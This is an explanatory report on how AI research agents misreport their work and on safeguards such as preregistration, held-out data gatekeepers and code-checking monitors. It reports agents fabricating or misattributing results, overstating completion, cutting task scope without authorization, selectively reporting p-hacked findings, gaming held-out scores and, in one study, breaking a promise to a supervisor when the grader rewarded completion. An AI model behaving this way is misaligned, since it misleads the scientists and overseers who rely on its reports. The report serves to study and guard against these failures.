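# How to keep AI research agents from reporting unverified or rediscovered results

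## How research agents work and how their reports go wrong

A research agent is an AI system that plans and carries out research steps (reading, coding, experiments, proofs, writing) with little human help. It is built on a large language model, a program that has learned from a huge body of text to produce text and code. Software around the model lets it search the literature, run programs, read the output and choose what to do next. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) counts a system as a research agent if the system, rather than a person, chooses the next action within at least one stage of research. A chatbot that answers a scientist's questions one at a time does not meet this definition.

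Machines that do research are older than language models. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) names Adam, a robot that studied yeast genes in the 2000s, as the first machine to make new discoveries through its own cycle of hypothesis and experiment. Adam expressed its hypotheses in formal logic. Ding and colleagues point out that this line of machines logged hypotheses and the origin of data in machine-readable form, so anyone could audit a claim. Today's agents write up their findings in ordinary prose. Their papers look like any other, and readers have to work out whether the underlying work is sound.

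### From question to paper

*FARS* (Tang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that wrote 166 machine-learning papers in its first public deployment. The system works in four stages, and no human intervenes during a project.

First, the system searches papers and code repositories for a gap and drafts a proposal around a single hypothesis. Other agents criticise the proposal, then accept or reject it. A planning agent turns an accepted proposal into an ordered list of tasks: set up the software, run the baselines (existing methods used for comparison), run the new method, decide whether the evidence justifies going on, and, if it does, do the finer analysis. An experiment agent writes and runs the code for one task at a time and saves the results. Finally, a writing agent turns the results into a manuscript.

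Simpler setups do the same job. In *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave ordinary coding agents a research field and a few pages of guidelines, and the agents went from idea to finished paper on their own. In mathematics, an agent may search for a proof instead of running experiments. It may write the proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step.

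Besides the paper, all this work produces artifacts, which are the code, logs, configuration files and result files. An agent in the study by Zhang and colleagues would leave a proposal, a structured plan, scripts, logs and a results file. Readers can use artifacts to compare the paper with what happened, but they often get only some of them. Of 24 working systems that Ding and colleagues examined, 83% had public code, but only 38% came with the seeds or execution traces needed to repeat a run.

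### Runs, seeds and kinds of result

A run is one execution of an experiment with fixed code, data and settings. A seed is the number that determines the random choices in a run, such as a model's starting values and the order of the training examples. If the agent changes only the seed, the score shifts a little, and the size of those shifts shows how much chance alone can change the score.

An attempt record is a complete list of the runs, analyses or proof attempts, including the failures. It shows how hard the agent searched. Provenance is the link from a reported value to the run that produced it. A paper can supply either one without the other.

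Exploratory and confirmatory results can look identical in a report. An exploratory result is one the agent found while still making choices about the hypothesis, data or method. A confirmatory result comes from a test fixed in advance and run on data or seeds that played no part in those choices. For this purpose, researchers often use held-out data, which they keep from the agent until the final test.

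Reproduction means obtaining a reported result again from the same data and the same or rebuilt code. Replication means testing the same claim on new data. A successful reproduction does not establish that the conclusions drawn from a result are correct. In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026), a reviewer re-ran every one of the agents' first drafts and got the reported numbers each time, but the reviewer's main objections concerned the conclusions the agents drew from them.

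### Seven ways a report can mislead

Research agents often write misleading reports. *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) had nine agents write follow-ups to 15 scientific papers, and 114 of the 135 submissions failed an integrity check. There are several kinds of fault, and a check that catches one kind can miss another.

- A fabricated number is a reported value that no run produced. Some papers in the study by Zhang and colleagues gave scores for baselines that the agent had never run.
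- A misattributed number exists in the artifacts but belongs to another experiment, metric or run. Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond fabrication*, found a paper that gave 0.1000 as a model's result; the value occurred 24 times in the agent's files, and the closest match was a configuration setting.
- Selective reporting presents the favourable results and leaves out the others. One agent in *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* opened its abstract with the largest of four estimates and omitted planned conditions that had come out differently.
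- A conclusion can outrun correct numbers. Another agent in that study presented a gain from its embeddings (lists of numbers that encode features of the data), although scrambled embeddings had changed the score just as much.
- A proof can be valid and prove the wrong statement. Suppose that a problem concerns all odd primes and the Lean version, by a slip, concerns even primes above 2: there are none, so the computer accepts a proof about nothing. A formal statement that differs from the problem it is meant to express is a misformalization.
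- A rediscovery is a result presented as new that somebody had already published or that follows directly from published work. An agent might announce a training trick that a neighbouring field has long used under another name, a trap that the guidelines of Zhang and colleagues warn about.
- A null result, meaning a test that did not detect the effect it looked for, can pass for proof that the effect is absent. "The correction does nothing" is too strong if the data held little to correct, as happened in one project in *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question*.

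The border between misattribution and fabrication is not sharp. Undark's *What the Rise of AI Scientists May Mean for Human Research* describes tests by Nihar Shah, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, and his colleagues. One system reported accuracies of 95 and even 100 percent on a task where the researchers had added noise that made such scores impossible. That system and a second one had apparently sometimes made up a dataset, analyzed it, and named the original dataset in the report. A run did produce the reported numbers, so strictly speaking they are misattributed, but the data were invented, and most readers would call the result fabrication.

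A missing source also doesn't prove fabrication, because the agent may have computed the value and never saved it. Alfaqeeh and colleagues therefore label a value that appears nowhere in the available files "not found" and do not count it as fabricated.

### Error, carelessness and knowing misreport

Much false reporting can be explained without dishonesty. *Open-Endedness Bench* (2026) scored the logs of agents trying to train a small language model faster. Of the experiments that the agents read as improvements, only 16% had beaten the best result so far, but later experiments built on 91% of them. On a chip-design task, the two figures were 29% and 52%. These look like errors of judgment, because an agent that meant to deceive its reader would be unlikely to use its own computing budget to extend a false result.

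Carelessness is a failure to check properly. In a case from Lee and colleagues, the model Claude Fable 5 planned to test four families of methods at two settings, but its launch script covered them at only one. The agent then wrote a program to confirm that the experiments were complete, but built it from the launch script's list instead of the plan. The program reported 41 of 41 runs complete even though four planned runs were missing, and the agent kept relying on it in later reviews.

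A misreport is knowing when the agent's own record shows that it had the contrary information in view. Alfaqeeh and colleagues cite InnovationEval, a benchmark in which agents made many near-identical training runs, submitted the best one for each dataset, and mentioned the selection in passing or not at all. The agents' transcripts showed that they were aware of the practice. Even so, "lying" is often the wrong word. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, which draws mostly on work with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, reports no direct and obviously intentional lying, but it describes the models' accounts of very hard tasks as often extremely misleading. When asked directly whether they had followed the full instructions, the models typically admitted at once that they had not. It is hard to say what such a model knew when it wrote its report.

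A reader deciding whether to believe a result seldom has to settle whether a misreport was an honest slip or a deliberate omission, because the response to both is to compare the report with the record of what the agent did. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos et al., 2026) defines overclaiming as a final response that asserts an action or a level of completion that evidence in the agent's own context contradicts. If an agent reports that it read a file and the transcript shows that it never opened the file, the agent overclaimed, whatever the reason.

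The cause still matters for two reasons. Developers need to know where the behaviour comes from to stop it, and the comparison works only if the record is sound. Tang and colleagues observe that an agent that controls both the execution and the account of it can depart from the plan in ways that are hard to detect afterwards. They therefore have separate software assign the tasks and check that the outputs are complete. This is a convenience if the agent is careless, but close to a necessity if it shapes its files to please a reviewer.

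Agents also withdraw false claims, sometimes unprompted. In the two case studies in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), the agents started with more marketable claims and dropped them in favour of negative results. The researchers found five cases in which helper agents had invented or misrepresented results. The lead agent had caught all five, though its instructions told it to double-check the helpers' work. Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists' outputs 'less novel' than human work* describes a study of 936 agents in which one publicly corrected its own headline result. But agents in that study often overstated null findings when their papers were evaluated on the text alone.

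### Why agents raise the stakes

Human scientists commit all of these faults too. The first difference with agents is that each attempt costs less. Agents produced the 117 papers of Zhang and colleagues for about $9 each, taking roughly 4 to 13 hours per paper. At that price, an operator can order far more papers than anyone will read carefully, and an agent can try many variants of an idea and write up whichever came out best.

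Checking ideas has not become easier at the same rate as producing them. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) calls agents conjecture machines because they make ideas abundant, but testing an idea in most sciences still takes laboratory time while cells grow and reactions finish. Checking is easier in mathematics, where a computer can verify a formal proof. But people still have to understand the result, and Thang Luong, who leads work on one of the company's mathematical agents, expects "proof indigestion" as machines produce breakthroughs faster than humans can review them.

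Muddled writing used to be a hint of muddled work, but agents now write well enough that the hint is mostly gone. Zhang and colleagues had an AI judge (a language model that grades or reviews other work) score papers from the manuscript alone, on a ten-point scale. Papers by the coding agent Claude Code, running a model from early 2026, averaged 5.45. Human submissions to ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, averaged 5.42 after weighting for the conference's acceptance rate. When other AI reviewers could open the code and logs, Claude Code's average fell by 0.85. Some of that drop may come from the change of reviewer, but the manuscript-only judge was also poor at assessing human work. It scored accepted ICLR papers only 0.25 points above rejected ones, compared with a gap of 1.52 among human reviewers.

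Training may make these problems worse. Developers improve models by reinforcement learning, in which a grader scores the model's attempts and training reinforces whatever scored well. If the grader cannot easily tell good work from work that only looks good, training reinforces both. Redwood Research suspects this is the main cause of overselling, and much research work is hard to grade.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) provides experimental support for part of that story. The researchers took copies of an intermediate version of OpenAI's o3 model and trained them further on invented documents. Some copies were taught that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and others were taught the reverse. Each copy then had to choose, in a coding task, between finishing and keeping an explicit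 promise to a supervisor. Copies taught that the grader rewards completion broke the promise 87% of the time, against 9% for those taught that it rewards honesty. With a version from earlier in o3's training, the figures were 40% and 24%, so sensitivity to the grader had grown during training. The experiment shows that the mechanism can operate, but the percentages do not transfer to agents in use, because these versions had received no safety training and the task was not a research paper.

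### A running example

Suppose an agent writes a paper on a new method for training an image classifier. With the usual method, accuracy on a standard test set averages 71.0 percent. The agent reports 72.2 percent for the new method and calls this an improvement. Results vary between random seeds with a standard deviation of 0.8 points, so a typical run lands roughly 0.8 points above or below the average. The agent does not report how many runs it made.

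The sentence in the abstract would read the same whether 72.2 was the new method's average over many runs, the result of its only run, the best of twenty runs, or a value from another configuration in the agent's files.

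## How often agents' papers misdescribe the work behind them

A reader would have to open the agent's files to find out what the 72.2 in the running example stands for. Lee and colleagues had an AI judge examine the agents' files for the 135 papers in their benchmark, *Into the Unknown*, published in October 2026. The judge failed 114 of the papers on integrity. That number depends on the grading rule and even more on which agents wrote the papers.

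### The benchmark

Ten scientists, nearly all current or former staff of US Department of Energy laboratories, supplied the problems. For each of 15 existing papers, one of its authors proposed a follow-up that nobody had published, as far as they knew, and listed the conditions a good version would have to meet. The papers cover fields such as quantum computing, plasma physics and materials science, and every follow-up needs only a computer. About half of the tasks have no score to beat. In one, the agent has to find out how much hardware noise a quantum algorithm can tolerate before its output fails, and decide for itself which experiments to run.

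The language model Claude Opus 5 expanded each proposal into a task description and a list of grading questions, and the scientists corrected both line by line. Nine agents then attempted all 15 tasks. Each agent received the original paper with its code and data, had internet access and no time limit, and handed in a paper, code and logs. Agents had often quit early in trial runs, so the researchers restarted any agent that stopped until it judged its work complete, for up to five rounds.

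Lee and colleagues graded every submission on three conditions:

- Integrity: the work is free of fabrication and of claims that nobody can verify. For example, reported numbers must trace to the logs.
- Completeness: the paper, the code and the required records are all there.
- Sufficiency: the result clears the bar that the scientist set.

The task description stated all of these conditions, so an agent that reported a number with no supporting log entry broke an explicit instruction.

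The judge was OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, running as an agent with access to the submitted files. It answered each grading question four times, and a paper passed a question if at least three of the four answers were favourable. A paper had to pass every question under a condition to meet that condition. To check the judge, scientists read some of the papers without knowing which agent had written them. The judge had reached the same verdict as the scientists on all 41 points about whether a paper had met its goal. The scientists were judging papers rather than logs, though, so their agreement is weaker evidence that the integrity verdicts were right.

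### What the judge found

None of the 135 submissions met all three conditions. The only complete one, written by GPT-6 Astra, passed on integrity but fell short of the scientist's bar. In total, 21 papers passed on integrity.

Many failing papers had more than one fault. Of all the failing papers, 90 disagreed with their code, 85 reported numbers that contradicted the recorded evidence, and 68 claimed work that the agent had not done. Less often, agents used held-out data during development (23 papers), drew misleading comparisons or conclusions (21), or misreported baseline results (15). Only two papers had hard-coded results, meaning numbers typed into a program and passed off as its output.

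So the usual problem was that a paper misdescribed real work. Alfaqeeh and colleagues hand-labelled a sample of numbers from the same benchmark and likewise found that about four in five of the unsupported numbers did exist somewhere in the agent's files.

Poor record-keeping was even more common than misreporting. In 128 of the 135 submissions, required files or records were missing or inadequate. These included a plan timestamped before the test runs, training logs for each seed, and a record of what the agent had tried. Without them, a reader would struggle to confirm even an accurate paper.

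Agents seem to have invented results outright more often in 2025. In *MLR-Bench*, Chen, Xiong and colleagues (2025) collected 201 research tasks from machine-learning workshops and had Claude Code, running Claude 3.7 Sonnet, carry out the experiments for ten of them. In eight of the ten, the reported results came from synthetic or placeholder data, which is the source of the often-repeated figure of 80%. In the execution logs, this tended to happen when the code crashed or a software dependency would not install, and the agent generated simulated results instead. It did so even when told not to fabricate results.

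Human reviewers caught some of these cases from the paper alone. One pointed out that random sampling should score close to 0.5, but the paper reported 0.65. The AI judge in that study caught more because it could also read the code and the logs.

Comparing eight in ten with two in 135 would overstate the improvement. The 2026 category is narrower because it doesn't include programs that compute an accuracy from an invented dataset without hard-coding the result, and the tasks and judges also differ. Still, the 2026 judge could see all the submitted files and mostly found mismatches, so newer agents probably replace failed experiments with made-up ones less often.

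### Differences between agents

The table gives each agent's integrity results and the median running times that Alfaqeeh and colleagues list for the same submissions. The last three agents use open-weight models, which anyone can download.

| Agent | Papers passing every integrity question (of 15) | Papers passing at least 90% of them (of 15) | Average share of integrity questions passed | Median hours per paper |
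|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 | 13 | 97.8% | 1.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 9 | 88.7% | 2.9 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4 | 9 | 90.4% | 5.3 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | 66.5% | 7.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 0 | 65.3% | 4.8 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0 | 0 | 59.5% | 7.5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0 | 0 | 64.6% | 19.5 |
| Kimi K3 | 0 | 0 | 57.4% | 5.6 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0 | 0 | 54.4% | 13.9 |

Six of the nine agents produced no clean papers, while GPT-6 Astra produced 11, so the overall failure rate of 84% doesn't describe any one agent well. For someone running GPT-6 Astra, its own rate of 4 failures in 15 is a better guide, though the sample is small and the exact 95% confidence interval runs from about 8% to 55%. GPT-6 Astra was also the judge, and a second AI judge passed twice as many papers as it did in a sample of 30, so the absolute rates are less reliable than the large gaps between agents.

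Results also differ widely between successive models. Claude Opus 5 had no clean papers and Claude Opus 5.5 had four, so any figure for "AI agents" in general will go out of date quickly.

### How much the strict rule matters

Each paper was checked against about 18 integrity questions on average and counted as clean only if it passed all of them, so even a small failure rate per question leaves many papers with at least one failure. If an agent passed each of 18 questions independently with probability 0.9, only 0.9<sup>18</sup> ≈ 15% of its papers would be clean. Claude Opus 5.5 passed 90% of its questions, and 4 of its 15 papers (27%) were clean. That is somewhat higher than 15%, as one would expect if failures cluster in the same papers.

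Lee and colleagues also report results under a looser rule, which requires a paper to pass at least 90% of the 18 questions. A paper can therefore fail one question but not two. Under this rule, 31 papers pass on integrity instead of 21, and the failure rate falls from 84% to 77%.

All ten extra passes go to the three agents that already had some. The other six agents failed an average of at least a third of their integrity questions, or at least six per paper, so the strict rule does not explain why they had no passes.

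The strict rule has more effect on the other headline result, that no paper met all three conditions. Under the 90% rule, 15 papers count as complete and 12 meet the scientist's standard. The study does not report the overlap, but the figures for each agent imply that at most eight papers could meet all three conditions. A fair reading of the zero is that very few papers meet the conditions under the 90% rule, and none of them is without a fault.

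A single failed integrity question may concern a paper's central result or only a side experiment, so it is a good reason to send the paper back but not a strong reason to discard it.

### Three behaviors in the logs

To see where the faults came from, Lee and colleagues examined 64 trajectories (step-by-step logs of an agent's actions and messages) for three behaviors they had defined in advance. An AI agent marked candidate passages, and three of the researchers checked every label. The three agreed on 156 of the 192 labels and settled the rest by discussion.

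In 58 of the 64 trajectories, the agent showed lenient self-verification, meaning it treated a limited check as proof that the whole task was done or accepted a result despite evidence against it. In one quantum-computing task, Claude Opus 4.8 had to test its method on four benchmarks with two hardware layouts. Its checking program covered only one layout, but the agent recorded a pass for both. In another task, the same model confirmed that its 24-page paper compiled without errors or leftover placeholders, and announced that every check had passed. Much later, it noticed that a table listed only 17 of the 27 features its method used. Formatting checks are easy to automate, and a long list of passes can make the science look more carefully checked than it was.

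Insufficient backtracking, in which the agent recognises that it has missed a requirement but reports the shortfall instead of going back to fix it, appeared in 34 trajectories. In one, GPT-5.6 Sol was developing a new way to model the forces between atoms. Its method beat the established one when trained on 80% of the data but did worse when trained on all of it. It also missed the target for data efficiency and did worse on all three additional metals. After substantial attempts to improve the method, the agent wrote the paper around these results. Such a paper can be honest with the reader even though it doesn't solve the scientist's problem.

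In 21 trajectories, the agent reduced the scope of its task without authorization, replacing required work with fewer experiments, an easier comparison or a narrower goal. One agent was simulating radiation damage in a material and stopped a batch of 48 simulations because it was too slow. It later decided that it had a "budget" for only 25 to 30, although the task had no time limit. Human researchers routinely make cuts like this. A cut becomes misreporting when the paper still describes the original plan or doesn't mention the change.

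The percentages describe only seven of the agents, because the published list of audited trajectories includes none from GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5. All six trajectories without lenient self-verification came from GPT-5.6 Sol, which was also the only one of the seven with any clean papers. This fits the idea that lenient self-verification leads to false reports, though one agent is weak evidence for it.

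### A completion check that could not fail

Claude Fable 5's completion check reported that 41 of 41 runs were done, but four planned runs were missing. Those four were also missing from the launcher, the script that starts the runs. This was probably a mistake, since the log contains no decision to drop them. Hundreds of steps later, the agent imported the launcher's list into the check as the list of expected runs. In its final review, it cited the check's result and declared that no experiments were outstanding.

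The work is complete if every planned run has finished. The program tested only whether every run on the launcher's list had finished. Such a test can catch a run that crashed, but not one that the launcher never started.

Operators should build the completion check from the plan as it stood before the first run, not from a file that the experiment code uses or produces. The check should flag planned runs that have no result, as well as results that have no planned run, which the paper should disclose as additions. Operators can easily test the checker by adding a made-up run to a copy of the plan, which a working checker will report as missing. Claude Fable 5's program would still have printed 41 of 41, because it never read the plan.

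A check can also pass because it has nothing to compare. In another task, Claude Fable 5 tried to count how many of 136 simulated conditions would change category if it altered one part of its analysis. The script returned zero, but its next line crashed on an empty list, and the agent discovered that a bug had left the comparison column blank. After the agent fixed the bug, the count was 107. Without the crash, the zero could easily have ended up in the paper as evidence of a robust result.

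The same weakness appears when one agent evaluates another agent's results. In *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*, Trehan and Chopra (2026) describe four attempts to turn a machine-learning idea into a paper. They used six agents for planning, evaluation and outlining, and Claude Code for the experiments and the writing. Three attempts failed. The fourth produced a paper that was accepted after human and AI review at Agents4Science 2025, a conference that required AI systems as first authors.

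The agents repeatedly declared success on degenerate results, which look like findings but carry no information. In one case, the prediction error was exactly zero, and the only thing to predict was a dummy signal. In another, the baseline reached less than 10% of its published score, so matching or beating it would have meant nothing. Even in the attempt that succeeded, nobody flagged degenerate output until a human stepped in.

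Trehan and Chopra attributed these misjudgments to the evaluating agent's reliance on report files from the experiment stage. It did not examine the raw logs, so any optimism in the reports carried over into its evaluation. They propose having a program go through the raw outputs, or strictly instructing the evaluating agent to use those instead of the summaries. The study covered four ideas with one implementation of each, too few to show how common the problem is or how well the remedy works. But as in the 41-of-41 case, the check relies on the agent's account of the work, so it misses errors in that account.

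### Longer runs did not give better papers

Lee and colleagues found no sign that agents caught more of their own errors when they worked for longer. They compared running time with the share of integrity questions passed, using Somers' D, a statistic that ranges from −1 to 1. It is positive if longer runs tend to have higher pass rates, negative if they tend to have lower ones, and near zero if there is no pattern.

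When the researchers compared different agents on the same task, longer runs went with worse papers (D = −0.31, 95% confidence interval −0.45 to −0.17), mainly because some of the weakest agents were also the slowest. DeepSeek V4 Pro took a median of 19.5 hours per paper, and GPT-6 Astra took 1.3. When they compared runs of the same agent on different tasks, D was −0.02 (interval −0.20 to 0.18).

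Extra time may still help, since agents may run longer on harder tasks and the two effects could cancel out in this comparison. Even so, a long run is no reason to trust a paper more. Outside checking took far less time than the research. The agents spent 1,943 hours producing the 135 submissions, over 14 hours each, and the judge graded them in 63 hours, about half an hour each.

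## Separating exploration from confirmation

An agent that decides what to test after looking at the results can mislead its reader even if it reports every number accurately. The usual remedy is to separate exploration from a confirmatory test and to preregister that test, which means writing down the plan before running it.

### Significant results from data with no effects

Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026), in *Inference After Coding Agents*, measured what happens without this separation. They simulated a randomized trial of an employment program with 2,000 participants and nine outcomes, such as earnings, debt and self-rated health, each measured after 6 and 12 months. The program had no effect on any outcome. They then asked coding agents to explore the data and report one compelling, defensible finding.

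A standard test produces a p-value, the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if there is no effect. By convention, a p-value of 0.05 or less counts as significant, so a valid test of a nonexistent effect comes out significant 5% of the time. The agents reported significant findings in 54% of cases with Claude Opus 5.5, 74% with Claude Sonnet 5.5, 88% with GPT-6.1-Sol and 98% with GPT-6-Luna. With GPT-6-Luna, they also reported them in 97% of cases on real data from three published studies, after the researchers had altered the data so that the treatment could not have had an effect.

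The analyses themselves were mostly valid. The researchers took programs that GPT-6-Luna had written for a version of the trial with a real effect and ran them on new datasets without one. Those programs gave significant results 4.1 to 5.9% of the time, about as often as a valid test should. The reported p-values were wrong because the agent had used the same data to choose each analysis and to test it.

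The agent's own account of its choices is little help. In another task, GPT-6-Luna studied whether immigration lowers public support for welfare. It ran regressions on six outcomes and reported the one with "the clearest negative estimate", though in its log it described the extra regressions as a "breadth check, not a result-driven decision". The researchers then reran the agent on random subsets of the countries. It chose the same analysis in 79 of 500 subsets where that analysis gave a p-value at least as low as the original, and in 32 of 500 where it did not. Some agents also corrected their p-values for the number of tests they had run, but this did not fix the problem because they had decided which tests to run, and so which to count, after seeing the data.

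How much an agent searches also depends on the wording of the request. *Reporting Under Pressure* (2026) describes an earlier experiment with two coding agents and four published datasets with null results. Both agents' estimates stayed stable even when the prompt asked outright for significant results, but they did not stay stable when the prompt presented the same search as a way to bound the uncertainty.

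### The procedure

1. **Explore.** The agent tries whatever it likes and keeps an attempt record. The operator puts the held-out data out of its reach before this step begins, since nobody can make the data fresh again afterwards.
2. **Freeze the plan.** The agent writes down what it will test and how. The operator's system timestamps the file and stores it where the agent cannot edit it.
3. **Run the test once,** on held-out data or fresh seeds. A program outside the agent's control should release the data only after the plan is in storage.
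4. **Log every deviation,** with the time, the reason and whether the agent had already seen any results.
5. **Label each result** exploratory or confirmatory. If the agent changed the test after seeing its outcome, the result is exploratory again.

In the running example, the agent has found a training method that scores 72.2 percent, against an average of 71.0 for the usual method. Its plan might read:

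- Hypothesis: the new method has a higher average accuracy than the usual one.
- Primary metric: accuracy at the end of training on a set of images that the agent has never used.
- Baseline: the usual method, with the same training time and the same amount of tuning.
- Exclusions: repeat a crashed run with the same seed, and count every other run.
- Sample size: 29 new seeds for each method.
- Stopping rule: finish all 58 runs before comparing the methods, and add none afterwards.
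- Decision rule: claim an improvement only if the 95% confidence interval for the difference lies above zero.

With a standard deviation of 0.8 points, about nine runs per method give an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of 1.2 points. But the agent probably noticed the method because of a good run, so the true gain is likely to be smaller. If it is 0.6 points, an 80% chance of detecting it takes about 29 runs per method. The stopping rule also matters, because an agent that keeps adding seeds until the comparison looks good has a much higher than 5% chance of eventually claiming an improvement that isn't there.

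People often leave the decision rule, which says what results would count as support, out of an analysis plan. This is risky with agents. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) told agents to look for findings that supported a hypothesis. The share of one agent's verdicts that supported the hypothesis rose from 10% to 90%, while its estimates hardly changed. A plan that specified only how to calculate the estimates would not have prevented this.

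Retraining with new seeds can show whether a gain was luck, but it can't reveal whether the agent tuned the method to one set of test images. A claim about images in general therefore also needs a test on new, held-out images.

Operators should check that the plan exists before they release anything, because agents in Lee and colleagues' benchmark often failed to submit required files, including timestamped plans.

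### What the second test adds

Suppose an agent explores 1,000 hypotheses, of which 50 are true. Its tests have a significance threshold of 0.05 and a power of 0.8, so they detect a true effect 80% of the time. Exploration produces 40 true positives (0.8 × 50) and 47.5 false ones (0.05 × 950), so only 46% of the findings are true. Retesting them all on fresh data leaves 32 true findings (0.8 × 40) and about 2.4 false ones (0.05 × 47.5), which raises the share of true findings to 93%. Retesting takes 87.5 extra tests on average and loses eight true effects, on top of the ten that exploration had already missed.

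In general, let *t* be the share of hypotheses that are true, *w* the power and *α* the threshold. Among the hypotheses that pass *k* tests in a row, the share that are true is

*t w*<sup>*k*</sup> / (*t w*<sup>*k*</sup> + (1 − *t*) *α*<sup>*k*</sup>).

Each passed test multiplies the odds that a hypothesis is true by *w*/*α*, which is 16 here. The odds are 1:19 at the start, 16:19 after exploration, and 256:19 after the retest.

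The formula assumes that every test has the same power and that the agent retests every finding, or at least doesn't choose which ones to retest by a rule that favors false ones. It also assumes that the tests are independent once we know whether the hypothesis is true. A bug that inflates the score in the first test will probably inflate it in the second, in which case the retest adds very little evidence.

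Another assumption is that a false hypothesis passes exploration only 5% of the time, and this is the one agents are most likely to violate. The table shows what happens if false hypotheses pass at the rates Gunsilius and colleagues measured on data with no effects. In the last two rows, every true hypothesis passes exploration. The retest always follows a fixed plan, with a power of 0.8 and a threshold of 0.05.

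| False hypotheses that pass exploration | True and false findings after exploration | Share true | True and false findings after one retest | Share true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% (analysis fixed in advance) | 40 and 47.5 | 46% | 32 and 2.4 | 93% |
| 54% (Claude Opus 5.5) | 50 and 513 | 9% | 40 and 25.7 | 61% |
| 98% (GPT-6-Luna) | 50 and 931 | 5% | 40 and 46.6 | 46% |

In the last row, exploration has filtered out almost nothing, so a finding that survives the retest is only about as trustworthy as one that has passed a single valid test. A second retest would bring the share back to 93%. The last two rows are probably too pessimistic for most projects, because the measured rates come from agents that were free to pick any outcome, and an agent with one narrow hypothesis has less room to search. Findings still need more confirmation when the agent has searched more freely.

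### How held-out data wears out

Held-out data provides an unbiased test only until someone acts on the results. Each time an agent adjusts its work in response to a score, a little information about the held-out examples leaks into its choices.

Suppose 1,000 held-out images have yes-or-no labels set by coin flips, so no classifier can beat 50% on new images. An agent submits 100 classifiers that guess at random, and learns only whether each one scored above or below 50%. It reverses the answers of those that scored below, then combines all 100 by majority vote. The combination will score about 60% on the held-out images but only 50% on new ones. The best single classifier would have scored about 54%, so most of the false gain comes from combining the answers. An agent can do much the same thing unintentionally if it keeps every change that raises the held-out score and drops the rest.

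The operator can limit the number of queries. With ten classifiers instead of 100, the combination would score only about 53%. The operator can also return coarser answers. If the agent changes its answer for a single image and sees the accuracy move from 60.0 to 60.1 percent, it has learned that image's label. Rounding the score to the nearest percent would usually hide the change. Coarse answers slow this leak but don't stop it, since the agent in the example saw only "above" or "below". So the operator should also keep a final dataset that is never used for optimization, and test on it only once.

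Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *The Reusable Holdout*, worked out how to answer many questions from the same held-out data without wearing it out so fast:

1. The operator splits the data into a training set, which the analyst (here, the agent) may study freely, and a holdout set, which only a gatekeeper program can read.
2. The agent asks for a value, such as the accuracy of a classifier, and the program calculates it on both sets.
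3. If the two values differ by less than a threshold, which the program blurs with a little random noise, the program returns the training value. The agent learns almost nothing about the holdout set.
4. If they differ by more, the agent has probably fitted quirks of the training data. The program returns the holdout value with some noise added, and deducts one from a fixed budget.
5. When the budget runs out, the program stops answering, and the operator has to find new data.

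The noise keeps any single example from influencing the answers much. This idea comes from differential privacy, a set of techniques for publishing statistics without exposing the individuals whose data they summarize.

In the coin-flip example, suppose there are also 1,000 training images and the threshold is seven points. A random classifier's scores on the two sets rarely differ by that much, so the program would nearly always return the training score. The agent would end up with a majority vote that scores about 60% on the training set and 50% on the holdout set. That gap is large enough for the program to return the holdout score, and the agent would find out that its classifier is no better than chance.

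The method suits quantities that are averages over many examples, and it needs a fairly large holdout set. It fails if the agent can access the data without going through the program.

### Anthropic's research environment

Anthropic has combined several of these safeguards in an environment where agents look for ways to train misbehavior out of language models. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 ten problems, including deception and prompt injection (obeying instructions hidden in a document or tool output). Five agents worked on each problem in parallel for up to 48 hours, and each agent could retrain a small open-weight model for about half an hour per idea.

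Before training, the agent writes a short paper with the motivation, related work, training objective, data and settings, but no results. The system freezes this text and later posts it unchanged next to the score, so the agent cannot invent a rationale afterwards. One AI monitor reads the code and rejects methods that use benchmark data or take training data from a stronger model. Another compares the code with the paper and rejects the method if the two differ in substance or the paper omits anything needed to repeat the run. The evaluator scores only approved code, and the agent needs a new approval after any edit.

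The evaluator is a separate program. It runs under its own user account, and the operating system prevents the agents from reading the held-out data. The agents get back only aggregate scores. For each benchmark, the score is the share of the gap to a perfect result that the method has closed:

(score after training − score before) / (1 − score before).

A negative value means training made the model worse. Agents try to raise the geometric mean of this share over three to five benchmarks. If any benchmark fails to improve, the mean is zero, so an agent gains nothing by doing well on one benchmark at the expense of another.

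The researchers tested what happens without that last safeguard by scoring one team on a single prompt-injection benchmark. The team's best method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark. On two other prompt-injection benchmarks that the team had not seen, the method widened the gap by 11.9% on one and closed 2.0% of it on the other.

Fresh seeds would probably not have exposed this failure, since the gain on the first benchmark may well have been real. But a confirmatory test has to be as broad as the claim, and "this method reduces prompt injection" is a much broader claim than "this method does better on this benchmark".

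The same thing happened in a larger experiment on jailbreaks, prompts that trick a model into helping with something harmful. Three teams of eight agents each optimized a different benchmark and together trained and scored 453 methods. The median agent's best method closed 69.3%, 24.2% and 79.2% of the gap on the three benchmarks. But when the researchers tested each team's winner on three held-out refusal measures, the average change was within 0.03 of zero on a scale from 0 to 1. Some methods had raised their scores by making the model refuse almost everything. With one of them, the model answered only 6% of harmless requests. A separate check for excessive refusals disqualified such methods.

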